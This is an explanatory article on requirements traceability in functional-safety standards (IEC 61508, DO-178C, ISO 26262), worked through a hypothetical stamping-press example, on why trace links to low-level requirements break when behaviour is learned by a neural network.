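# Can learned agents satisfy functional-safety traceability standards?

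## What is requirements traceability, and why do safety standards ask for it?

Requirements traceability is the practice of recording links between each requirement on a system and the design, code and tests that implement or check it, so that an engineer can follow them in either direction. Functional-safety standards call for these links where a software fault could injure someone. The most relevant standards here are IEC 61508, for industrial control and protection systems in general; DO-178C, for airborne software; and ISO 26262, for road vehicles. They were developed for software that people write from a specification. A system that learned its behaviour from data also has requirements and tests, but nobody wrote the learned part between them, and it is unclear what a link into that part would point to.

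### Functional safety and integrity levels

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes IEC 61508. Its short guide to the standard defines functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on a system operating correctly in response to its inputs (IEC, 2004). For example, a sensor that cuts the power before a motor overheats provides functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation protects against the same hazard, but it is not functional safety because it does not respond to an input.

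Engineers write two kinds of requirement for a safety function. The first, which comes from the hazard analysis, is what the function must do. The second, which comes from the risk assessment, is how certain it must be that the function works when needed. This depends on how bad the injury would be and how often people come near the hazard. IEC 61508 grades this certainty by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. Cars have a similar scale, from ASIL A to D, with D the strictest. In aviation, Level A is the strictest and applies to software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident, while Level E is the least strict. Developers must work more rigorously to meet a stricter level.

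Much of that rigour concerns how people develop the software, because of how software fails. Hardware parts break at random, at rates engineers can estimate, but a software error is a systematic failure. It has a definite cause, and it goes away only when someone changes the design, procedures or documents behind it. IEC 61508 defines systematic failure this way, and *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, repeats the definition. Testing alone cannot find every such error, because a complex system can behave in more ways than anyone can test. The standards therefore also call for evidence of how each piece of the software came to be there.

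Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) analysed 34 incidents in which control systems went wrong. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44% of them, changes after commissioning of 20%, and design and implementation of 15%. The sample is small and the analysis dates from 1995, though HSE's *Out of control* (2003) maintains that the findings still hold. Trace links help a good deal with changes but less with a poor specification, because a team can trace a wrong requirement all the way into the code.

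### A press, from hazard to test

Engineers usually draw the development process as a V. They work down the left arm, refining hazards into system requirements, then software requirements, then design and code. They then work up the right arm, testing each level against its counterpart on the left. The Bureau of Indian Standards text describes the V as the basis of the life cycle in IEC 61508 and related standards, which also let developers adapt it.

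In a hypothetical metal-stamping press, an operator feeds sheets by hand through an opening covered by a light curtain (a row of infrared beams). The hazard is that the ram closes on the operator's hand. The curtain is 400 mm in front of the tool, and a hand moving at 2 metres per second covers that distance in 200 ms. The engineers keep 50 ms in reserve and require the ram to stop within 150 ms of the hand crossing the curtain. Because the operator could lose a hand and reaches in hundreds of times a shift, the risk assessment in this example gives SIL 3.

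The software requirement follows by subtraction. The curtain needs up to 20 ms to report a broken beam, and the valve and ram need up to 100 ms to come to rest, which leaves 30 ms for the controller. Its designers choose a loop that runs every 10 ms, reads the curtain and switches the valve off within the same pass. In the worst case, the hand breaks a beam just after a reading, so the controller waits 10 ms for the next one and takes up to 10 ms more to finish the pass, for a total of 20 ms, which is within the 30 ms limit.

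| Level | Number | Content | Parent | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | H-1 | Ram closes on a hand | none | none |
| System requirement | SYS-4 | When anything breaks the curtain while the ram is closing, the ram shall stop within 150 ms (SIL 3) | H-1 | T-4: push a rod through the curtain of the real press and time the ram |
| Software requirement | SW-12 | The controller shall switch the valve off within 30 ms of the curtain signal | SYS-4 | T-12: send the controller a simulated signal and time its output |
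| Low-level requirement | LL-31 | Every 10 ms, read the curtain; if it reports a broken beam while the ram is closing, switch the valve off in the same pass | SW-12 | T-31: run the function alone with every combination of inputs |
| Code | check_curtain | The function that does this | LL-31 | T-31 |

A table of this kind is a trace matrix. A reader can follow it down from the hazard to the function that addresses it, or up from the function to the reason it exists. Real matrices are messier because one requirement often leads to several functions and one function may serve several requirements.

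### What the links are for

According to VALU3S's *Traceability Management for Safety Software*, forward traceability shows whether later stages carry out earlier decisions, while backward traceability shows whether an earlier decision called for what the later stages contain.

Suppose the hazard analysis of the press had also produced SYS-5: the ram shall not restart by itself when the operator withdraws the hand. Everybody agreed to it, but nobody implemented it or wrote a test for it, so no test fails. In the matrix, the row for SYS-5 has empty cells. NASA's *SWE-052*, a rule on traceability in both directions, treats an empty cell as a sign of a gap in the tests.

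Suppose that a programmer, to prevent stops caused by flying dust, adds a function that waits for three successive reports of a broken beam before passing the signal on. The third reading can come 30 ms after the hand breaks the beam, and the valve output can then take until 40 ms, which is 10 ms over the limit. Testing may well miss this. T-31 feeds its inputs straight into check_curtain and so bypasses the new function. T-12 passes if the simulated signal arrives just before a reading, and T-4 passes if the valve that day is a little faster than its limit. Tracing backwards exposes the problem more reliably, because the new function has no requirement above it.

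NASA calls such an item an "orphan" and has the project team decide whether it is needed. If it is, the team adds the missing requirement. If the new requirement has no parent because it arose during design, aviation engineers call it a derived requirement, and someone has to review its effect on safety. For the dust filter, that review would reveal the extra 20 ms. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) points out that under DO-178C, code that doesn't trace to a requirement counts against the applicant even if it works correctly.

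The third use of traceability is in handling changes. Suppose the factory fits a heavier tool, and the valve and ram now need 120 ms. The total rises to 170 ms, which breaks SYS-4. Engineers can use the links to see what they can change and what each change would affect. They could relax SYS-4, but they would then have to reopen the analysis of H-1, because the reserve shrinks from 50 ms to 30 ms. Or they could cut the controller's share to 10 ms, but they would then have to shorten the loop to 5 ms, reword SW-12 and LL-31, and rerun all three tests. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) reports that IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 both require developers to do this kind of analysis before a change, and that nearly 65% of practitioners find requirement changes a significant challenge. *Software Engineers' Information Seeking Behavior in Change Impact Analysis* (2017) stresses that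 the analysis must cover the affected requirements and the tests to repeat, as well as the code.

All this depends on fine-grained links. A single link from the whole specification to the whole program would be accurate but useless. Eclipse S-CORE's *Traceability concept*, which sets rules for an open-source vehicle-software project, therefore requires links at the level of individual requirements for safety-relevant work.

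In practice, a trace is often just a comment above a function that gives a requirement's number, as *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) explains. An engineer has judged that the function and the requirement belong together. This does not prove that the code is right, and a careless engineer can still paste a number such as "LL-31" above any function. Traces are useful mostly because they make somebody think about the justification and make it visible when there is none.

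Links can also become outdated. Rahimi and Cleland-Huang, in *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017), warn that ordinary changes to code and requirements can invalidate links, and with them the safety case, the structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. Schlathölter (2026), in *ReqToCode*, attributes the problem to keeping traces in documents separate from the software, and proposes putting references in the code for the build process to check automatically. These checks would catch a link to a deleted requirement, but would be unlikely to catch a link to the wrong requirement.

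### Three meanings of one word

So far, "traceability" has meant links between requirements and their implementation. People also use the word for two other kinds of record, and the differences become important when a system learns.

One is the record of which version of which data went through which training run to produce which model. Many people call this lineage or provenance. Aravantinos and Diehl include such a link, from the version of the training data to the learned weights (the numbers in a neural network that are set during training), and remark that developers easily lose track of it.

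The other is the record of events in operation. For the press, it might show that the curtain reported a broken beam at 14:03:07 and that the valve output switched off 18 ms later. The European Union's AI Act uses "traceability" in this sense. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically to ensure "a level of traceability of the functioning" of the system. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the duty takes effect on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

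Writing on AI often treats these two as the same thing. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers who must comply with Article 12, recommends logging what the model did, along with dataset version numbers and training-run identifiers. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls record too little, because many failures begin in how people delegate to a system and oversee it. It proposes a richer log, but one that still records events.

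In functional-safety standards, traceability chiefly means links to requirements. IEC 61508's list of software techniques includes forward and backward traceability between safety requirements, architecture, design and tests. Aviation may be starting to shift from the traceability of code to the lineage of data and models. Zietsman, whose paper also promotes a framework for documents that govern AI systems, describes the draft European aviation standard for AI, ED-324, as making this change. But lineage may not replace links to requirements. If a neural network controlled the press, its makers could know exactly which images trained it and keep a perfect log of every stop, and still have no equivalent of the link from SW-12 to check_curtain.

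### Two places for a learned agent

A learned agent is a system that chooses actions using a model trained on data or by trial and error. The term covers both a small neural network that controls a valve and a large language model that plans its own steps and calls software tools. Safety standards can apply to such an agent in two different roles.

In the first role, the agent is part of the product. For example, the manufacturer might replace the light curtain with a camera and a neural network that decides whether a hand is in the opening and when to stop the ram. The safety function itself then relies on learned behaviour. In the second role, the agent is a developer. The press keeps its light curtain and its 10 ms loop, but a language model wrote check_curtain. The machine runs ordinary code, which a person can read, test and link to LL-31. The doubt is about how far to trust the model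 that wrote it, and the standards have a procedure for establishing trust in development tools, called tool qualification.

The Bureau of Indian Standards text makes nearly the same distinction. Its Usage Level A is for AI inside the safety-related system, and Level B is for AI that developers use only while building it. Researchers are already studying AI in the developer role. *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* uses language-model agents to generate system models together with their links, from requirement to verification. Analog Devices' *Can AI Code Be Safe?* lists the 16 properties that IEC 61508 expects of safety software, including predictability and the ability to be safely modified, and examines whether a developer could still show them for AI-generated code.

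One project may involve both roles. For example, a coding agent could write the software that trains the camera network. Good evidence about the code would then provide little information about the network.

### Who judges compliance

Standards bodies write the rules but do not approve products. An IEC subcommittee with members from national committees writes IEC 61508. The current edition dates from 2010. Voting on the software part of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026. According to IEC (2026), one of the changes moves the traceability requirements out of the individual development phases and into one table that applies to the whole software life cycle. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

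Regulators decide whether a product may go into service. In aviation, these are chiefly the Federal Aviation Administration in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which enforce DO-178C when they certify aircraft. In other industries, independent assessors do much of the judging by checking the developer's evidence against the standard. Zietsman notes that evidence under DO-178C must pass review by someone other than the person who produced it, and that higher levels require more independence.

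An assessor can use the trace matrix to examine a system that someone else built. For the press, the assessor might pick SW-12 and ask to see its code and test result, then pick a function at random and ask which requirement it serves. With the original controller, the developer can answer both requests in a few minutes. With the camera and the neural network, the developer could still produce a test result for SW-12, but the assessor would have no obvious function to pick for the second request, because the network is not divided into functions that each serve a requirement.

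## What do IEC 61508, DO-178C and ISO 26262 require?

DO-178C, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 all require a developer to be able to show an assessor which code implements a given requirement and which requirement a given piece of code implements. They differ in how detailed these links must be and in whether the developer may offer an alternative. Whether an alternative is allowed could matter a good deal for a learned agent, because its developer cannot supply the usual links.

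### DO-178C: trace data by level

DO-178C is built around objectives, such as that high-level requirements are traceable to system requirements, and its annex gives the levels at which each one applies. The company seeking approval (the applicant) must show evidence for every objective at its software's level. For traceability, the evidence is a set of recorded links, in both directions, between:

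- system requirements and high-level software requirements
- high-level and low-level requirements
- low-level requirements and source code
- software requirements and test cases
- test cases and test procedures
- test procedures and test results

A high-level requirement, like SW-12 for the press, states what the software must do. A low-level requirement, like LL-31, is detailed enough for a programmer to write code from it without making further design decisions. A test case gives the inputs and the expected output, and a test procedure gives the steps for running it.

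Level E has no objectives, Level D has 26, Level C has 62, Level B has 69 and Level A has 71. The biggest increase is from D to C, because Level C is the first level at which the applicant must produce low-level requirements, trace them upwards and downwards, and verify both the design and the code. Most of the objectives added at Level B concern whether the requirements, design and code are verifiable and suit the computer they will run on. Level A adds a stricter coverage measure, explained below, and a check on any compiler-generated machine code that has no counterpart in the source code.

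DO-178C also requires more independent verification for more critical software. According to Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, someone independent must verify that the program complies with its low-level requirements at Levels A and B. Only Level A requires independent verification of the program's response to abnormal inputs.

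### What Level D leaves out

Level D is for software whose failure would have only minor consequences. The applicant still links system requirements to high-level requirements, and high-level requirements to tests, and sends derived high-level requirements to the people who assess the system's safety. But the objectives for low-level requirements and source code do not apply, so links into and out of the low-level requirements are not required. In the matrix for the press, the rows for LL-31 and check_curtain would disappear.

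Dmitriev and colleagues use this gap to apply the existing standard to a neural network. Engineers write ordinary textual requirements for the network and trace them to the system requirements. They finish training the network before the software process begins, and it does not learn after that. Because a network is a series of simple arithmetic operations, a programmer can write code directly from it, so it can serve as the low-level requirements. Nobody can map the weights to particular functions, but the weights are part of the low-level requirements, which Level D does not require engineers to trace. Engineers test the finished program against the textual requirements as they would any other program.

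*Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, gives example requirements for a hypothetical system that reads runway signs through a camera while an aircraft taxis, and for the neural network within it. One system requirement is to recognise a sign less than 75 metres away. The corresponding requirement for the network is to recognise a sign between 10 and 30 pixels high. The system has 500 ms to detect a sign, and the network may use 100 ms of that to process the image. The figures are arbitrary, but the example shows that an engineer can trace and test such requirements without looking inside the network.

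The integrity level depends on how the aircraft uses the system's output. If the system only reads signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them, it is Level D, and the development and verification objectives are achievable. If it brakes the aircraft when the pilot ignores a "do not enter" sign, it is Level C. If it guides an aircraft with no pilot, it is Level B or A. Low-level requirements and their links are required only from Level C upwards, and Dmitriev and colleagues consider those links unachievable for a neural network.

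The argument for Level D seems sound as a reading of the objectives. But the requirements are lighter at that level because a pilot can catch the mistakes, and engineers understand the network no better than they would at Level A. Dmitriev and colleagues trained a prototype network and tested it on simulated and real images of airport signs, but the system itself is hypothetical, so no regulator had to decide whether to accept it.

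### Structural coverage

Even a complete trace matrix can miss code that no requirement calls for. The function check_curtain is linked to LL-31, but a link to a whole function does not account for every line inside it. Structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests exercise, can reveal such lines. Under DO-178C the tests must come from the requirements, so if they never exercise some part of the code, then a test is missing, a requirement is missing or incomplete, or the code does something nobody called for.

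At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision (such as the whole expression in an "if" statement) evaluate to both true and false. At Level A, they must also achieve modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires showing that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Suppose the press controller should switch the valve off under this condition:

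(beam broken AND ram closing) OR stop button pressed

Four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | Beam broken | Ram closing | Stop pressed | Valve off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

Test 1 alone runs the statement that switches the valve off. Tests 1 and 2 together make the decision come out both ways. Tests 1 to 4 satisfy MC/DC because tests 1 and 2 differ only in the beam, tests 1 and 3 only in the ram, and tests 3 and 4 only in the stop button, and the outcome changes within each pair. Trying every combination would take eight tests. A decision with *n* independent conditions needs as few as *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, against 2^*n* for every combination, so ten conditions could take 11 tests instead of 1,024.

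Now suppose that a technician once needed to move the ram with the curtain blocked, and a programmer added a service mode:

((beam broken AND ram closing) OR stop button pressed) AND NOT service mode

No requirement mentions a service mode, so no requirements-based test switches it on. The four tests give the same results as before and still exercise every statement and both outcomes of the decision. But they no longer achieve MC/DC, because no two of them differ in the service mode. An engineer who investigates the missing coverage finds a condition that can disable both the curtain and the stop button and that traces to no requirement.

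Coverage would not show that the programmer had forgotten the stop button altogether, because there would be no condition to exercise. Only the forward link from the requirement would reveal the omission. Coverage also stops being useful if somebody writes tests by reading the code, since that person would switch the service mode on just to fill the gap. It reveals little about a neural network, where a single input can run all of the code.

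### IEC 61508-3: recommendations by SIL

Part 3 of IEC 61508, which covers software, contains tables of techniques for each phase of development. It grades each technique by SIL as recommended (R), highly recommended (HR) or not recommended (NR), or gives a dash for no recommendation either way. The current edition grades every traceability entry R at SIL 1 and 2, and HR at SIL 3 and 4.

| Phase | Forward traceability | Backward traceability |
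|---|---|---|
| Software safety requirements | From system safety requirements to software safety requirements | From safety requirements to the perceived safety needs |
| Architecture | From software safety requirements to architecture | From architecture to software safety requirements |
| Detailed design | From software safety requirements to design | none |
| Module and integration testing | From design to test specifications | none |
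| Validation | From software safety requirements to validation plan | From validation plan to software safety requirements |
| Modification | From software safety requirements to modification plan | From modification plan to software safety requirements |
| Verification | From design to verification plan | From verification plan to design |

These links are coarser than those in DO-178C. They run from the requirements through the design to the tests, and source code has no separate entry, although the detailed-design phase includes coding.

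They are also less binding, because a developer can leave out a highly recommended technique if they justify the omission and the assessor agrees. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for developers and assessors, allows alternative techniques that "meet the spirit" of the standard if the assessor finds them appropriate for the task and the SIL. In principle, the maker of a learned agent could therefore propose a substitute for a missing traceability link.

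The substitute would have to be rigorous. An advisory annex to Part 3 defines three degrees of rigour. R1 has limited or no objective acceptance criteria, as with engineering judgement or field trials. R2 has objective criteria that can give high confidence, such as a coverage figure. R3 is systematic reasoning that the software has the desired property, such as a formal proof. The annex suggests R1 for SIL 1 and 2, R2 where available for SIL 3, and the highest rigour available for SIL 4. The press is SIL 3, so good results from factory trials of the camera network would fall short on their own.

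The recommended structural coverage also rises with the SIL. IEC 61508 highly recommends that tests run every statement from SIL 2 and take every branch from SIL 3. It highly recommends MC/DC only at SIL 4.

### What the entry on AI covers

The architecture table's entry for "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" covers only that use of AI. It has a dash at SIL 1 and NR (not recommended) at SIL 2, 3 and 4. People sometimes read it as a general warning against AI. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* reports the grades correctly but omits the limit to fault correction, summarising the guidance as saying that AI is not recommended above SIL 1.

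Part 7, which describes the techniques, describes this one as a system that forecasts faults and corrects them during operation, using rules that engineers can derive from the specification and check against it. This sounds much more like the rule-based expert systems of the 1990s than a neural network. For the press, the entry would cover a program that detected drift in the light curtain and compensated for it, but not a camera network that detects hands or a language model that wrote check_curtain. A developer can still use a technique rated NR with a detailed rationale.

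The camera network gains little from this narrow wording, because the rest of Part 3 still applies to it. According to Analog Devices, over 200 requirements contribute to the standard's 16 software properties. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) reports that nobody he knows who is working on the next edition sees any way for a deep-learning network to fulfil Part 3. This is one consultant's account of his colleagues' opinions, but those colleagues know the text well. If they are right, deleting the line about fault correction would not make the network compliant.

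### ISO 26262: safety requirements and software units

Part 8 of ISO 26262 requires each safety requirement to have a status, an ASIL and a unique identifier that stays the same throughout the product's life. Each requirement must also refer to its source at the level above, to the requirements at the level below (or the part of the design that implements it), and to the specification for verifying it. These links are mandatory from ASIL A to ASIL D, whereas DO-178C relaxes its traceability requirements at Level D.

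The ASIL mostly affects how engineers write and check the requirements. At ASIL A and B, ISO 26262 highly recommends informal notation, such as plain text. At C and D, it highly recommends semi-formal notation, such as diagrams whose symbols have defined meanings. To check the requirements, it highly recommends an informal walk-through at ASIL A, a more structured inspection at B and above, and semi-formal verification, such as executing a model, at C and D.

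Part 6 of ISO 26262 covers software down to the unit, the smallest piece that engineers test by itself. Verification must show that each unit complies with its design and give confidence that it contains no unintended functionality. Part 6 highly recommends requirements-based tests at every ASIL, statement coverage at ASIL A and B, branch coverage from B upwards, and MC/DC at D. If coverage is too low, the developer must add tests or give a rationale.

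A unit in this sense has a design that somebody wrote before the code. Engineers choose the camera network's architecture, but they don't write a design for what a given group of weights should do. A developer could treat the whole network as one unit and trace it to the requirement "detect hands". That link would be true but too coarse to be of much use.

ISO 26262 covers only hazards from malfunctioning behaviour and excludes "nominal performance" (ISO, 2018). If a car's network runs exactly as its engineers built it but fails to recognise a pedestrian in fog, engineers usually treat this as a shortfall in performance, which falls under a separate standard, ISO 21448. So even flawless traceability under ISO 26262 would leave out one of the more likely ways for a learned component to cause harm.

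### What makes evidence acceptable

Every link leads to an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or a test report, and the assessor has to decide whether it is good enough. For example, the assessor has to judge the report on test T-12, which shows that the press controller switched the valve off 18 ms after a simulated curtain signal.

The test report must identify the version of the controller software, the revision of the test procedure and the simulator the engineers used. It needs its own identifier so that the traceability matrix can refer to it, and it must be under configuration control, so that nobody can change it without leaving a record. If the report covers version 2.0 and the press runs version 2.1, the assessor will reject it or demand proof that the change made no difference.

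A competent person must also review the report, with as much independence from the author as the integrity level requires. IEC 61508 sets the required independence for the assessment as a whole. The 61508 Association gives the recommended minimum as an independent person at SIL 1, a separate department or organisation at SIL 3, and an independent organisation at SIL 4. At SIL 3, an independent person in the same department is not enough. The standard favours the more independent option when the design or technology is new, as a neural network in a press would be.

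Finally, the report must bear on the claim it supports. T-12 measures the controller's delay without moving a ram, so it is evidence for SW-12 but not for SYS-4, which concerns how soon the ram stops. Zietsman stresses that evidence for DO-178C must demonstrate the property in question under the conditions for which the applicant claims it, and must not contradict related records.

A learned agent can meet some of these criteria fairly easily. Dmitriev and colleagues note that the rules for configuration management work for any kind of data, though large datasets may need special attention. A developer can give a training set or a file of weights a version number, store it securely and record every change, just as for source code. It is much harder to show that such a file, or any other record offered in place of a trace link, relates to a particular requirement.

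### The next editions

The third edition of IEC 61508 is close to publication. Voting on Part 1, the general requirements (IEC, 2026), closed on the same day as voting on the software part. The changes include new rules on the independence of people who carry out assurance activities and a clarification about AI in the scope.

*BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the 2025 draft that BSI, the British standards body, released for comment, shows what such a clarification might look like. It uses three technology classes from ISO/IEC TR 5469. Class I software can be developed under existing functional-safety standards. Those standards are not sufficient for Class II, but engineers can identify additional methods that give the software the necessary properties. Nobody can yet identify such methods for Class III. In the draft, IEC 61508 applies on its own to Class I, but applies to Class II only together with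 ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft gives no route for Class III software, though a note allows SILs for the hardware that runs it.

The corresponding clause in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3* lists all three classes after the words "does apply", with no condition on Class II or III. This is probably a drafting error, since it conflicts with Part 1. The published text may differ from both drafts.

Much therefore depends on ISO/IEC TS 22440 for learned agents. Ladkin describes it as much more detailed than TR 5469 and says it covers deep-learning networks that are "encapsulated", or enclosed within a larger safety design. It is unfinished, and the comment period on its Part 3, which contains the worked examples, closed in April 2026. If the revised IEC 61508 comes out first and keeps the wording of the 2025 draft, it will refer developers of Class II software to a document they cannot yet use.

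The new software part also adds requirements on regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change to check that nothing else broke. For ordinary code, engineers can use trace links to choose which tests to repeat. Retraining a network can alter every weight, so engineers may have no good reason to skip any test.

ISO 26262 is further behind. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) listed AI among the topics for the third edition and expected publication in 2027. Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026) puts the formal draft in late 2027 and publication in the second quarter of 2028. But ISO opened a 12-week ballot on the draft of Part 8 on 14 October 2026, so the work may be ahead of Omnex's schedule.

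It is less clear how much the new edition will contain about AI. Omnex still lists machine-learning validation, including training data and "neural net drift", as a gap for the committees to address. The scope of the draft Part 8 includes safety requirements management, configuration management and verification, with no mention of AI. ISO has put its main guidance on AI in road vehicles in a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800.

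### The three standards compared

| | DO-178C | IEC 61508 | ISO 26262 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finest link | Low-level requirement to source code | Requirement to detailed design, and design to test | Requirement to its realisation in the design |
| Links at the lowest level with requirements | Level D: system requirements to high-level requirements to tests | SIL 1: all links recommended | ASIL A: all links mandatory |
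| Links at the highest level | Level A: all links mandatory | SIL 4: all links highly recommended | ASIL D: all links mandatory |
| Structural coverage | Statements from Level C, decisions from B, MC/DC at A | Highly recommended: statements from SIL 2, branches from SIL 3, MC/DC at SIL 4 | Highly recommended: statements at ASIL A and B, branches from B, MC/DC at D |
| Independence | Set for each objective, with most at Level A | Another person at SIL 1, another organisation at SIL 4 | Assessor from another team at ASIL C, another department or organisation at D |
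| Room for a substitute | Applicant proposes an alternative method to the regulator | Developer justifies another technique to the assessor | Developer gives a rationale for another method, but the links remain mandatory |
| AI in the current edition | None | One entry, on fault correction | None |
| Next step | Separate AI standard, ED-324, in preparation | Third edition expected in early 2027, with AI in its scope clause | Third edition at the draft stage, expected in 2027 or 2028 |

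## Where do the links break when behaviour is learned?

Suppose the maker builds the camera version of the press, with a neural network that classifies each image as "hand" or "clear". Engineers train the network by supervised learning. They collect thousands of images of the opening, label each one, and run an algorithm that adjusts the network's weights until its answers match the labels. They then freeze the weights, so the network does not change once the press is in service.

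### The press with a camera

Hazard H-1 stays the same, but SYS-4 changes slightly, from "when anything breaks the curtain" to "when a hand crosses the line where the curtain was". A light curtain reacts to any opaque object, so nobody had to define a hand. Now somebody has to decide whether a sleeve counts as a hand, and whether a fingertip behind a metal sheet does. *EUROCAE WG114* (Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, 2021) lists this difficulty first among the certification challenges of machine learning, which engineers tend to use for problems that are hard to specify.

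The timing works out much as before. The valve and ram need 100 ms, which leaves 50 ms. The camera takes an image every 10 ms, so up to 10 ms can pass before the next one. Transferring the image takes 5 ms, the network takes 10 ms and the controller takes up to 20 ms, for a total of 45 ms. The engineers can now write a requirement for the network:

ML-1: With the stated lighting, gloves and materials, the network shall return a result within 10 ms and detect the hand in at least 99.99% of images that contain one.

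The 10 ms follows from SYS-4 by subtraction, but the 99.99% does not. If the network misses the hand in one image, the next image comes 10 ms later and the ram can take 155 ms to stop. SYS-4 allows no late stops, so someone has to go back to the risk assessment and justify a rate of exceptions.

ML-1 also has a test, which uses labelled images that the engineers kept out of training. If the network finds the hand in all of about 30,000 independent images, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 10,000. Successive images of the same hand are not independent, so the test needs images of many different hands.

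Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, built links like these for a network that estimates a helicopter's take-off weight from 14 flight parameters. They could not specify the right output for a given input, so they wrote statistical requirements, such as a mean error below 3% of the maximum take-off weight. They propose treating these as the high-level requirements of DO-178C, because it is unclear how else to connect them to the standard.

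They also linked the trained model to the program that runs on the aircraft. They exported the network to a neutral file format, generated C code for the network's arithmetic and stored the weights separately as data. The program's output must match the trained model's output bit for bit. This link is arguably better than a requirement number in a comment, because a test can check it.

| Link | With the light curtain | With the camera | Does it survive? |
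|---|---|---|---|
| System requirement to the next level | SYS-4 to SW-12 | SYS-4 to ML-1 | Yes, but ML-1 allows some misses |
| Requirement to test | SW-12 to T-12 | ML-1 to labelled test images | Yes, with a pass mark below 100% |
| Model file to inference code | none | Trained network to the program that runs it | Yes |
| Low-level requirement to what implements it | LL-31 to check_curtain | Nothing to the weights | No |

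### Looking for the requirement behind a weight

A toy network shows why the last link fails. A real network would take thousands of pixels as input, but this one takes two numbers between 0 and 1: *s*, the share of the opening that an object fills, and *b*, the brightness of the image. It has two neurons, *h1* and *h2*, and an output *y*:

*h1* = max(0, *s* + *b* − 0.5)

*h2* = max(0, *b* − *s*)

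*y* = *h1* − 0.5 × *h2*

The controller switches the valve off if *y* is above 0.3.

| Image | *s* | *b* | *h1* | *h2* | *y* | Valve off? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare hand | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.65 | yes |
| Bare forearm | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | yes |
| Empty, dark tool | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.15 | no |
| Empty, bright glare | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | no |
| Hand in a black glove | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | no (wrong) |

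Suppose the training images were like the first four rows. The network gets all of those right and misses the black glove.

No low-level requirement covers just what the weight on brightness in *h1* does. The weight is 1, and if it were 0 the network would miss the bare hand, so "Detect bare hands" seems a good candidate. But the same weight makes the answer depend on brightness, which is why the network misses the glove, and it also affects the answer for the glare.

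An engineer can work out the rule by hand in the toy network, but nobody can in a network with millions of weights. Aravantinos and Diehl considered having software link each weight to the training examples that influenced it most. They rejected the idea because nobody can interpret the role of a single neuron, so a reviewer would learn nothing from following such a link.

In the press, a frozen network can give the same answer to the same image every time. Zietsman attributes the break to a loss of determinism, meaning that the same input no longer guarantees the same output, but that isn't quite right here. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the outputs of such a model are neither random nor unpredictable. Engineers need statistics to describe how often those outputs are correct.

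Researchers also disagree about how to classify a network's weights under DO-178C. The standard has a category called parameter data items, for data that changes what a program does without changing its code. Valot and colleagues put the weights in this category so that they can retrain the network without changing the code. Dmitriev and colleagues had earlier ruled this out for large networks, because DO-178C would then require engineers to verify all the behaviour that the weights produce. The helicopter project's statistical tests don't resolve this, since a mean error below 3% is weak evidence of how the network will perform on any particular take-off.

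### What could replace the low-level requirements?

Aravantinos and Diehl argue that the functions people give to neural networks generally have no low-level requirements. If engineers could break "detect a hand" down into precise steps, they could program those steps themselves. Because low-level requirements must be enough to write code from, Aravantinos and Diehl look for whatever the training software needs in order to produce a network, and match the rest of the classical artifacts in the same way:

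| Classical artifact | Neural-network counterpart |
|---|---|
| System and high-level requirements | The same |
| Low-level requirements and software architecture | Training data, network architecture and learning configuration |
| Source code | Inference architecture and weights |
| High-level tests | Validation and test data |
| Low-level tests | None |
| Executable code | The same |

The learning configuration includes every other setting that affects training, down to the software versions and the random seed (the number that fixes the algorithm's random choices).

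The mapping fits the definition, but a reviewer can also compare a low-level requirement with the code, for example by reading LL-31 next to check_curtain and seeing whether they agree. Nobody can do this with 40,000 images and a file of weights. The random seed is also a problem, because no engineer picked it with gloves in mind. Training on the same images with another seed gives different weights, and possibly a different answer for the black glove.

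Aravantinos and Diehl make the links to the data finer by adding a "domain coverage model", which breaks a high-level requirement down into the situations it covers. For the press, it might list bare hands, each type of glove, oily sheets and low sunlight. Engineers would link every image to a situation and every situation to the requirement. If the list included black gloves, the lack of images showing them would be obvious. The SAFECOMP safety conference rejected the paper in 2019, and one reviewer objected that the coverage model gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its requirements. That objection seems correct, because the links connect the requirement to the data but not to what the network learned from it.

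For the remaining artifacts, Aravantinos and Diehl propose tracing the engineers' decisions. Each version of the network would link to the previous one and to a score showing that it was better. They admit that a developer could cheat by submitting only the final version and claiming it was the first.

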